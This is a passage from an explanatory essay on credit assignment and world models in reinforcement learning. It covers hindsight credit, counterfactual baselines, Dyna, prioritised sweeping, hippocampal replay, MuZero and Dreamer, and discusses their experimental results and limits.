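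All this depends on h, which a network has to learn by predicting past actions from later outcomes. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed how to learn h from limited data as an open question. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method only on small tasks. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, the states in between looked the same whatever the choice, and random rewards arrived before the final one. Bootstrapping failed because it couldn't tell those states apart, and learning from full returns got worse as the noise increased. Hindsight estimates based on later states performed best. Those based on the total return did no better than the standard method, because they also had to model the noise.

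Using later states causes a different problem in the key task. Suppose the agent can see whether it has the key while it collects apples. If it has the key, every later state reveals that it took the key, so h = 1 and the ratio is 2 even for an apple. The apple rewards then count towards taking the key again. These errors cancel out over many episodes, but they bring back the noise.

COCOA, which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the later state with a learned description of the rewarding event. An agent eats apples whether or not it has the key, so knowing only that it ate one brings the ratio back to 1. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), this change reduces the spurious credit.

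### Taking luck out of the baseline

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made the apple rewards noisier. Their version has ten apples, which are all worth 1 point or all worth 10 in a given episode, and opening the door is worth 1. An agent that collects every apple gets 10 or 100 points, plus 1 if it opens the door. If it opens the door half the time, an ordinary baseline is 55.5. Each episode's return is then about 45 points above or below the baseline, almost regardless of what the agent did with the key.

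By the end of the episode, though, the agent knows what the apples were worth. A baseline that uses this information is either 10.5 or 100.5, and the return differs from it by only half a point in either direction, which reduces the variance by a factor of about 8,000.

The baseline can't include everything that happened later. If it included whether the door opened, it would predict the return exactly, every advantage would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues proved that the average policy update stays correct if the later information is independent of the action, given the state. To approximate this independence, they trained one network to summarise the episode in a way that helps predict the return, and another to predict the agent's action from that summary. Training penalised the first network for including information that helped the second.

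Mesnard and colleagues' agent learned to open the door quickly and consistently. An ordinary actor-critic agent needed about three billion steps to open it 80% of the time. Both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' methods did worse than Mesnard and colleagues' method, and they struggled even when every apple was worth 1, a version that ordinary actor-critic training solved perfectly. Mesnard and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned h caused this. Their own method has a similar weakness. In a simpler test with very little noise, its performance dropped because the summary still contained some information about the action.

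The four methods don't solve the same parts of the problem. The table compares them on the three difficulties that Pignatelli and colleagues identified.

| Method | Long delay | Weak influence | Many paths to the reward | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value transport | Bypasses it | Lets the agent discount noise between action and reward | No help | The agent retrieves the event that mattered |
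| RUDDER | Removes it if predictions are accurate | Assigns later noise to later steps | No help | A network can predict the return partway through |
| Hindsight credit | Doesn't use time as a guide | Removes unrelated rewards | Some help | The agent can infer past actions from outcomes |
| Counterfactual baseline | Helps only by reducing noise | Removes luck | No help | A network can separate luck from the action |

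An action's influence on reward can be weak for reasons other than noise. None of these methods would help an agent find a six-digit lock's combination, because they all need some successes to learn from. Hindsight credit helps when many paths lead to the goal, because it also updates actions the agent rarely takes. In a test with a rarely used shortcut to the goal, it estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately than the standard method.

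### Explaining the reward with a language model

These methods have to learn what matters almost entirely from the agent's own experience. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) proposed using a language model's existing knowledge. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a record of the agent's episode and asked which earlier events explained each outcome, and how strongly. Their algorithm, which they call an explanatory world model, then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their explanatory strength. It can repeat the process for each event, so that credit for finding stone passes back to the pickaxe that made it possible. As in RUDDER, the undiscounted total reward stays the same.

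The new method was tested on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, with all the reward moved to the end of the episode. PPO hardly improved on random play. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the new method scored about twice as high as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model. On WordCraft, a game about combining objects into new ones, all the methods solved the easy version. On the hard version, the new method came close to an algorithm that was given the true recipes, while PPO and LaRe learned little.

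These are large improvements, but the Crafter and WordCraft comparisons didn't include RUDDER, value transport or the hindsight methods, so they don't show that explanations work better than those methods. Keeping the total reward the same also guarantees the same best policy only if the agent doesn't discount the rewards afterwards, and the method allows discounting.

The main assumption is that the language model's explanations are right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which surveys similar hindsight methods for language agents, warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to tell luck from a real contribution. Crafter and WordCraft also largely follow common sense; for example, pickaxes help with mining stone. A harder test would be a door that opens only if the agent left the key behind.

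## Maze learners: assigning credit through simulated experience

The methods for the key-and-door task get more out of each episode by deciding where its reward should go. An agent that has a model of its environment can also go over the episode again in simulation. Dyna, which Sutton described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), does this by adding a world model to ordinary temporal-difference learning. The agent repeats four operations:

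1. It takes an action in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It uses the temporal-difference error from that step to update its values and its policy, as in actor-critic training.
3. It records the step in its model, which will then predict the same result for that action in that state.
4. It picks a state and an action, gets the reward and next state from the model, and applies the same update as in operation 2. It does this k times before the next real action.

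In the A, B, C chain from the backgammon section, the first real episode raised only C's value, to 0.5. An agent with a model can then simulate leaving B. The model predicts that it will reach C, so B's value becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.25. The agent can next simulate leaving A, whose value becomes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If it keeps simulating all three steps, the values approach the correct value of 1 without any further real experience.

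Planning of this kind is credit assignment carried out on imagined events. Each simulated step looks only one action ahead, but the next state's value already sums up what is likely to follow, so many shallow steps eventually give the same answer as one deep search. The best possible policy has values that satisfy

v(s) = max over a of E[r + γ·v(s′)]

where E is the average over whatever the action might lead to. Sutton called the process "relaxation planning" because it keeps adjusting values until they agree with one another in this way. A Dyna agent never forms a sequence of actions, so it plans only during learning and not at the moment of choice.

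Sutton tested Dyna in a 6-by-9 maze with barriers. The agent started with no knowledge of the layout, received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and then returned to the start. With k = 100, it had usually found the shortest path, which took 14 steps, by its fourth trip. Agents with k = 10 learned more slowly, and those with k = 0 much more slowly. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without simulation had learned only the last step before the goal, while one with k = 100 already knew good moves across much of the maze. In a later version that used Q-learning, agents took about 25 trips to reach their best performance without simulation, about five trips with five simulated steps per real step, and three trips with fifty.

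Simulation didn't shorten the first trip, because the agent's model contains no reward to pass back until the agent has found the goal. In the later version, that trip took about 1,700 steps regardless of how many steps the agent simulated. The comparison slightly overstates Dyna's advantage, because eligibility traces would also have credited the earlier steps of the first trip.

Eligibility traces give credit only to states that the agent visited before the reward in the same episode. Suppose the agent once went from a side corridor, D, to B and then ran out of time. In a later episode, it goes from A through B and C to the reward. Traces give D no credit for this reward, but a Dyna agent can credit D by simulating the step from D to B, even though it has never followed the whole route from D to the reward.

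### When the model is wrong

A model can also be out of date, and then the agent assigns credit for events that can no longer happen. Sutton tested this by changing the maze during training. He compared the original actor-critic version of Dyna with two Q-learning versions, one of which had a bonus for exploring. Each took ten simulated steps for every real one.

In the first experiment, he blocked the path the agents had learned and opened a longer one. The actor-critic version earned almost no reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. Both Q-learning versions found the new path after about 800 steps. In the second, he left the old path open and added a shortcut, which only the agent with the exploration bonus found.

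The shortcut was harder to discover because the agent's model still predicted a wall where there was now an opening. The agent had no reason to check, and further simulation only confirmed the old route. When a model instead predicts an open path where there is now a wall, the agent tries the path and discovers the error.

Each update adds the bonus to the reward. The bonus is proportional to √n, where n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, so an action untried for four times as long gets twice the bonus. Simulated updates include the bonus too, so its effect spreads back through the values like that of any other reward, and the agent may cross the whole maze to test a move it hasn't tried recently. These tests take time, and in a maze that never changes the agent would eventually do better without them.

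### Choosing which steps to simulate

Most of Dyna's simulated steps don't change any values. After the first trip, only the square next to the goal has a value above zero, so a simulated step almost anywhere else compares zero with zero. On a chain of a hundred states, with a step size of 1, a random simulated step has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the state that moves the credit back by one. Carrying the credit to the start would take about 9,900 random steps on average, compared with 99 if the simulation worked backwards from the reward.

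Moore and Atkeson, and separately Peng and Williams, published prioritised sweeping in 1993. The method finds the useful steps automatically. When the value of a state changes, the agent looks up which states lead to it and works out how large their errors now are. It puts these states in a queue, simulates a step from the one with the largest error first, and then adds that state's predecessors to the queue. As *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) explains, bad surprises count as much as good ones, because both mean the earlier estimates need correcting.

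Working backwards requires knowing what could have come before a state. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020), compared ordinary forward models with backward models, which learn to predict the previous state and action from the present state. By Bayes' rule, a backward model has to learn

P(s, a | s′) = d(s)·π(a|s)·P(s′|s, a) / d(s′)

where d(s) is how often the agent is in state s. This depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the maze. Suppose two corridors lead to a gate and the agent arrives through the left one 90% of the time. If it later comes to prefer the right one, its backward model is wrong even though the maze hasn't changed. A forward model doesn't have this problem.

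Errors in a backward model can do less harm than errors in a forward model. If a forward model wrongly predicts that a real state leads to the goal, simulation makes that state's value too high. A backward model starts from a real state whose value the agent has just updated and predicts which state came before it. If the predicted state doesn't exist, the agent has only given a wrong value to a state it will never visit. This protection is partial, because a backward model can also predict a real state that doesn't lead to the updated one.

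Chelu and colleagues found that whether forward or backward models work better depends on the shape of the environment. They built random chains with three layers of states. When 500 states led to 50 and then to 5, backward models gave more accurate values, because one discovery near the end applied to many earlier states. Forward models did better when 5 states led to 50 and then to 500. The value of a state with many possible successors is an average over all of them, which a forward model can calculate at once, whereas a backward model corrects the value from one successor at a time. In a small maze, backward models also sped up learning when rewards were random, but they too failed when rewards were very random.

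### Replay in the hippocampus

Prioritised sweeping favours the largest changes in value, but a large change is of little use if it doesn't affect what the agent does. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed ranking each possible update by how much extra reward it would bring. *Exploring replay* (2025) describes their theory as a synthesis of Dyna and prioritised sweeping. The priority of an update at state s is the product of two quantities:

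gain = Σ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)]·q_new(s, a)

need = Σ γᵗ·P(the agent is in s after t steps)

Gain is the improvement in the agent's choice at state s, summed over its possible actions. Need is how often the agent expects to visit s, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and at one junction it estimates left at 1 and right at 0. It then learns from a simulated step that right is worth 3, so it switches to right, and the gain is 3 − 1 = 2. If it expects to reach the junction once, ten steps from now, with γ = 0.9, the need is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the priority is about 0.7. If it had instead learned that left was worth 4, the error would also have been 3, and prioritised sweeping would have ranked the two updates equally. But the gain would have been zero, because the agent would have gone left anyway.

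Mattar and Daw used the theory to explain activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular location. When a rat pauses, cells for a series of locations often fire in quick succession, as though the rat were running along a path, which neuroscientists call replay. On a straight track, forward replay mostly happens before a run and reverse replay after it. In recordings that Diba and Buzsáki published in 2007, 841 of 887 forward sequences came at the start of the track and 395 of 464 reverse sequences came at the end.

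The theory predicts this pattern. An unexpected reward creates a large gain at the location just before it, then at the one before that, so the best sequence of updates runs backwards. Before a run, need is highest at the locations just ahead, so the best sequence runs forwards. The theory also predicts that a larger reward increases reverse replay and leaves forward replay about the same, which is what happens in rats. Rats shocked at the end of a track replay the path towards that end and then stay away from it, which makes sense if replay is for evaluating actions, including bad ones.

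It is less clear how a brain could follow this ranking. To know the gain from an update, it must first calculate what the update would do, which is most of the work of making it. Mattar and Daw offered their theory as an account of which memories are best to replay, without a mechanism for finding them. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) proposes a rule that needs less computation, based on how often the animal has had each experience and how the locations connect. In simulated mazes, this rule performed nearly as well as the full ranking.

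Not all replay seems to be for assigning credit. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people replayed possible future paths before making a choice. This replay was stronger when planning was more useful, as the theory would suggest. After people saw the result of their choice, however, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past. Wimmer and colleagues interpreted this as a way of preserving memories.

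### Reading credit from a model without simulating steps

A learned model can also assign credit without simulating experience step by step. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn to reach many different goals from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and receive a reward only at the goal. Along an expert's route through a large maze, the estimated value should rise with every step, but even slight noise in the estimates made it rise and fall, most of all far from the goal. An agent that follows such values can get stuck.

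Their model predicts where the agent will be over the whole future, instead of at the next step. For a state s and action a, this distribution over future states s⁺, called the occupancy measure, satisfies

d(s⁺|s, a) = (1 − γ)·p(s⁺|s, a) + γ·d(s⁺|s′, a′)

The first term covers the next state, and the second covers everything after it, using the model's own prediction from the next state and action. This is bootstrapping again, applied to locations instead of rewards, so information about distant consequences reaches earlier states while the model is learning. The model can also join recorded routes that cross, as Dyna does.

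The method then gives each action a reward according to how near its predicted future states are to the goal, g:

reward(s, a, g) = −(average of ‖s⁺ − g‖²)

Suppose one action leads to future states 1 and 3 metres from the goal, equally often, and another always leads to states 2 metres away. The average squared distance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 for the first action and 4 for the second, so the second earns more reward because its future states are less spread out. Venugopal and colleagues estimate this quantity from the inner workings of their generative model, so they don't need to sample future states.

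On 13 simulated movement and object-handling tasks, the new reward improved performance 2.2-fold over the same learning algorithm with a reward only at the goal. It also beat the alternatives on three tasks that involved controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. Venugopal and colleagues proved that the new reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof relies on assumptions about the environment and about how much of it the recorded behaviour covers. Some such assumptions are necessary because a square just behind a wall can be close to the goal in a straight line but many steps away.

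### Learning when to simulate

The designer of a Dyna agent sets how many steps it simulates. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) let the agent choose when to simulate. At each point in a maze, it could either move or spend time on an imagined path, and it had to learn from reward which was better.

The maze was a 4 by 4 grid with walls, and an agent that left on one side reappeared on the other. The agent first had to find a hidden goal. Each time it reached the goal, it earned a reward and was moved to a random square, from which it could return for another. An episode lasted 20 seconds of simulated time and a move took 400 milliseconds, so the agent could make at most 50 moves. A rollout of up to eight imagined moves took 120 milliseconds, so three rollouts took slightly less time than one real move.

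The agent was a recurrent network with 100 units. It received its location, the position of the walls, its last action and reward, and the elapsed time, and it could either move in one of four directions or perform a rollout. During a rollout, it sampled moves from its own policy while a learned world model predicted where each would lead. The rollout ended after eight moves, or sooner if the imagined path reached the place where the agent believed the goal was. The network then received the imagined moves and a signal for whether they had reached the goal. A rollout only gave the agent more time to process the information it already had about the maze.

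Jensen and colleagues trained the network by policy gradient on 8 million episodes, with mazes drawn from about 270 million possibilities. They froze its weights and tested it on mazes that were mostly new. Within an episode, the agent could adapt only through changes in the network's activity. After training, it chose a rollout about 30% of the time, but rollouts are quick, so they took up only about a tenth of each episode.

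Jensen and colleagues forced the agent to perform a set number of rollouts just after it had first found the goal, and found that it returned in fewer moves as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. The improvement was much smaller when they withheld the results of the rollouts from the network, so most of the benefit came from the imagined paths rather than the extra processing. The agent earned fewer rewards when they prevented rollouts. It also earned fewer when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned something about when a rollout was worth doing.

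To see how a rollout affected the agent's choice, Jensen and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful rollouts from the same maze, location and network state. A successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely. As they point out, REINFORCE does the same with real episodes, but a rollout changes the network's activity, and the change disappears at the end of the episode. The agent therefore assigns credit both through training, which slowly adjusts the weights according to real rewards, and through rollouts, which quickly adjust the policy according to imagined results. Unlike a Dyna agent, it also plans in Bush and colleagues' sense, at the moment of choice.

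With enough capacity and training, a network could in principle choose equally good moves without rollouts. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size used fewer as training went on. Rollouts seem to make up for what the network hasn't yet learned to do immediately.

Jensen and colleagues also gave the task to people online and analysed data from 94 of them. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by allowing for that person's reaction time when the screen showed the best route. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of each return to it, and the agent performed more rollouts in the same situations. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's probability of choosing a rollout was 0.19, which is well above chance but weaker than the 0.27 correlation between thinking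 time and distance to the goal. The correlation with the agent fell to 0.07 after accounting for distance. The agent's rollout probability therefore explains a little of the variation in thinking time that distance doesn't, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

The comparison with rats used Widloski and Foster's recordings of three animals in a maze with movable walls. The rats' replays tended to avoid the current walls and pass through the goal. When a replay reached the goal, the rat's next move matched the first replayed step 62% of the time, compared with about 40% for other replays. The difference was not significant on trials where the rat didn't know where the reward was. This fits the idea that replay guides choice, but a rat that already intended to go the right way might also replay the right path. To address this, Jensen and colleagues looked at series of replays during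 a single pause and found that later ones were more likely to reach the goal. This pattern could also arise if rats tend to stop replaying after one reaches the goal.

Some of the resemblance to rats was also designed in. Jensen and colleagues made rollouts run forwards from the agent's location, and only while it stood still. They also gave the network the option of performing a rollout, and set the rollout's maximum length, its duration, and the form in which the network received the result. The network learned to predict the effects of moves and the location of the goal because part of its training rewarded accurate predictions. From the reward for reaching the goal, it learned when to perform a rollout, how many to perform, and how to use the results.

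## MuZero and Dreamer: world models learned in order to choose actions

The models in the maze experiments had at most a few dozen locations to predict. In a video game, the agent sees an image with thousands of pixels, most of which have no effect on its score, so the designer must choose what the model predicts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose model predicts only rewards, values and good moves. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented the third version of Dreamer, whose model also reconstructs what the agent sees.

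### Searching with a learned model

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by searching through future positions. Its programmers supplied the rules of each game. MuZero replaces the rules with three functions that it learns:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
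- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a proposed action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one state at a time. Each pass through the tree starts at the present state and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

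Q(s, a) + c·P(s, a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return the search has found so far after taking action a in state s, and P is the policy's probability for that action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken the action, N(s) is the total for all actions in s, and c is about 1.25. The second term is large for actions that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

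When the search reaches an action it hasn't tried before, the dynamics function adds one new state to the tree and the prediction function estimates its value. The search then passes this estimate back along the path, adding the predicted rewards, and updates each action's average value and visit count.

Suppose the search has taken move A three times, with an average return of 0.5, and move B once, with a return of 0.4. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.875 and B scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 2/2 = 0.9, so the search follows B. It tries a new action from the state after B, and the prediction function gives the resulting state a value of 0.8. Without discounting or rewards along the way, B's average rises to (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6.

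MuZero plans each time it has to choose a move. It makes 800 search passes in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, and then chooses according to how often the search took each move. It rarely has to search to the end of the game, because the predicted value estimates the reward that would follow the last state in the tree.

### How reward shapes the model

To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a moment from a recorded game and ran the model forward five steps, using the actions the agent had really taken. They then compared the model's predictions with what had happened:

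loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), for steps 0 to 5

MuZero trains its reward prediction to match the reward the agent received. In board games, it trains its value prediction to match the final result. In Atari, the value target is the real rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows, which is bootstrapping again. MuZero trains its policy to match the search's visit counts for each move at that moment. Since searching usually finds better moves than the policy alone, the policy learns to choose immediately the moves it previously needed a search to find.

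All three functions contribute to the value predicted at the fifth step. The representation function produces the initial hidden state, the dynamics function produces the next five, and the prediction function computes the value from the last one. Training backpropagates the error through this chain and adjusts the weights of each function to reduce it. In Ms. Pacman, for example, the ghosts are edible for a short time. Whether they are edible now affects the score a few steps later, so training pushes the model to keep this information in its hidden state. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the next image, so training does not push the model to record the colour of the walls.

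MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched it in chess and shogi, without being given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. It beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 of them. Another version reran the search on past play to get fresh training targets. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent trained on the same amount.

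Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained the same network on Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, without search. It learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. They suspect that search gives a stronger learning signal. Search compares several actions from the same state, whereas an agent learning only from its own play sees the result of the action it took.

### Value equivalence

A model can be wrong about what happens next and still lead to the right decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, a model produces the update

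T v(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)]

where E is the average over the actions π might take and the states they might lead to. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update in every state for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a door leads to a left room worth 1 or a right room worth 3, with equal probability. A model that predicts the door always leads to a third room, worth 2, gives the same update as a correct model. If the task changes so that the left room is worth 5, the correct average becomes 4, but the model still gives 2. Including the new values in the set of functions would have ruled this model out.

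Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model remains. In a maze with 50 squares and four actions, four suitable policies and 50 independent value functions would be enough to identify the true model. An agent that learns one task encounters far fewer, so its model can leave a lot out, which is useful when the model is too small to represent everything. They also showed that the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size is.

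*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) takes this further by dropping the set of functions. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), a simplified form of MuZero's loss puts an upper limit on the error defined in *Proper Value Equivalence*. That gives MuZero's training a theoretical justification, but doesn't guarantee that the learned model is value equivalent in practice.

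### How much planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured what search adds to MuZero. They trained versions that used search for only some purposes, on eight tasks that included Atari games, simulated movement, Go on a small board and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% that of the full MuZero.

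| Search sets training targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it improved both the targets and the experience the agent learned from. After training, the policy alone did nearly as well as the full agent on most tasks, though search remained crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum. A search only two steps deep performed reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban. The next section describes an agent that rivals MuZero in Sokoban without any built-in model.

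Hamrick and colleagues tested a common argument for having a model, that planning helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Ms. Pacman and then evaluated them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores fell sharply with more. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but scores levelled off well below what agents achieved when trained directly on the new mazes.

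The simulator made no errors, so model error can't be the whole explanation. The search also relies on the value function and the policy, which generalised poorly. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy favours it, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. The value function had rarely been trained on the results of unlikely actions, so its estimates for them were inaccurate.

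In Go, search can add a lot when the policy and the model are both good. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and its play kept improving when they allowed up to 10 seconds. It matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, the improvement from more search was small and stopped at around 100 simulations.

### Where MuZero's model breaks down

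He and colleagues tested the model directly in three simple, deterministic environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned. The predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even when the actions came from the policy that had collected the training data and the sequence was no longer than those used in training.

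The errors were larger for sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. Early in training, the model often misjudged the better policies that the agent would learn later, except in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps. This limits planning, because searching further won't reveal that an unfamiliar course of action is good if the model doesn't predict it. Sutton's maze agents without an exploration bonus missed the new shortcut for a similar reason.

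He and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the policy's influence from the search, so that it considered all actions equally, and replacing the learned values with random rollouts inside the model. In pole balancing, the learned model supported some useful planning. In the other two environments, planning with it failed completely, although the same search worked with a perfect model. When they restored the policy's influence, the search spent more time on familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

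The policy term in the search formula therefore saves time and also keeps the search away from predictions that are likely to be wrong. He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent policies and values, rather than by finding new plans. Their three environments are much simpler than Go, so their explanation may not hold in games where long searches clearly improve play.

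### Dreamer: practising inside the model

Dreamer's world model encodes each image as a compact representation and combines it with a memory of earlier steps. From the two together, it reconstructs the image, predicts the reward and predicts whether the episode will continue. Its loss has three parts:

loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss measures errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the end of the episode. The dynamics loss trains the model to predict the next representation from the past and the chosen action, before it receives the next image. The representation loss makes the representations themselves easier to predict. The encoder could give every image the same representation, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. Dreamer prevents this by ignoring the last two losses once they are small, so that training concentrates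 on the prediction loss. Samuel had to prevent the same problem in checkers.

Dreamer uses the model to train an actor and a critic. Starting from a recorded situation, the actor chooses actions and the model predicts their results, over a horizon of 16 steps. The critic estimates the return beyond that. Working backwards from the end of the imagined rollout, the estimated return at each step is

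R = r + γ·c·[(1 − λ)·v + λ·R′]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate of the value that follows, and R′ is the estimated return R one step later. The factor c is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise. At the last step, R is the critic's value. The actor learns by REINFORCE, with the critic's value as a baseline.

Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997. If an equal reward arrived at every step forever, the first 16 steps would account for only about 5% of the return, so the critic has to supply nearly all the information about the distant future. An imagined action gets credit as soon as it leads to a state to which the critic assigns a high value, even when the reward is hundreds of steps away.

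Dreamer samples its actions in the real environment from the actor, without looking ahead. It plans only during learning, as Dyna does, but unlike Dyna it trains its actor entirely on imagined experience. Its critic also learns from recorded episodes.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To find a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a large, randomly generated world, players have to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, describes a task with a sequence of 12 items, sparse rewards and episodes of up to 36,000 steps. All the Dreamer agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Each trained for nine days on one graphics processor, without human examples. None of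 the other algorithms tested in the paper found any diamonds.

*TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that Dreamer completes Minecraft's diamond task only occasionally, and suggests that limited long-term memory may be responsible. Dreamer's developers also made blocks easier to break, because an agent acting partly at random would rarely hold down a key for long enough. The discount factor limits credit assignment too. A reward 2,000 steps away (100 seconds of play) keeps only about 0.25% of its weight, so the diamond does little to directly reinforce cutting down the first tree, and the agent has to learn that step from rewards for earlier items.

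*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of human players without practising in the game itself. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards for 20 tasks, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model. During this last stage, a penalty discouraged the policy from moving too far from the players' behaviour. Like the policy term in MuZero's search, this penalty keeps imagined actions closer to situations the model has learned about.

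In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model. Practice inside the world model improved on imitation most for the hardest items, and the agent also reached them sooner. But the researchers gave it a sequence of intermediate tasks leading to diamonds, so it didn't have to work out the order itself.

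### Learning from reward or from observations

MuZero's training signal lets it use all its capacity for the current task, but its hidden state may omit something a new task requires. Suppose an agent learns to reach a maze's exit and then receives a new reward for finding a blue room. If its model never recorded wall colours, the agent has to relearn the representation as well as the rewards. Dreamer's training signal favours recording colours from the start, but the model also learns details that may never matter. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this design as a task-agnostic world model with a task-specific actor-critic.

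The division in Dreamer is only partial, because its reward predictions also affect the representation and its policy determines what experience it collects. Dreamer 4 has a stricter division, in which information about the current task can influence the policy and reward predictions but not the predictions of future images. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also trained the video predictions on ordinary play, because training them on sequences selected for success would have made the model too optimistic.

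Experiments have given different results on how much learning from observations helps. When the Dreamer researchers blocked one signal or the other from shaping the representation, performance depended mainly on reconstructing the input, not on predicting rewards and values. When Hamrick and colleagues added image reconstruction to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. The amount of data may explain the difference, as He and colleagues expect the richer signal from observations to help most when experience is scarce. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero described in *Reinforcement Learning*, fits this idea because it is designed to learn from little data and adds a loss for predicting its own next hidden state.

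Reconstructing observations doesn't protect an agent when the environment changes. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tested agents in a maze with two altered rooms. The standard Dreamer model gave no warning in either room, while a version that estimated how reliable its predictions were gave warnings in both. An agent that acted on these estimates reached the goal at step 190, compared with step 362 for the original.

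### What should count as a world model

By 2025, researchers were using "world model" to mean several things. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, uses it as a synonym for model-based reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* uses it for a system that turns a robot's motor commands into simulated video. Commercial interest has also grown. World Labs and Yann LeCun's company AMI each raised about $1 billion, according to *World Models*, a 2026 essay co-written by De Witte, whose own company works on world models.

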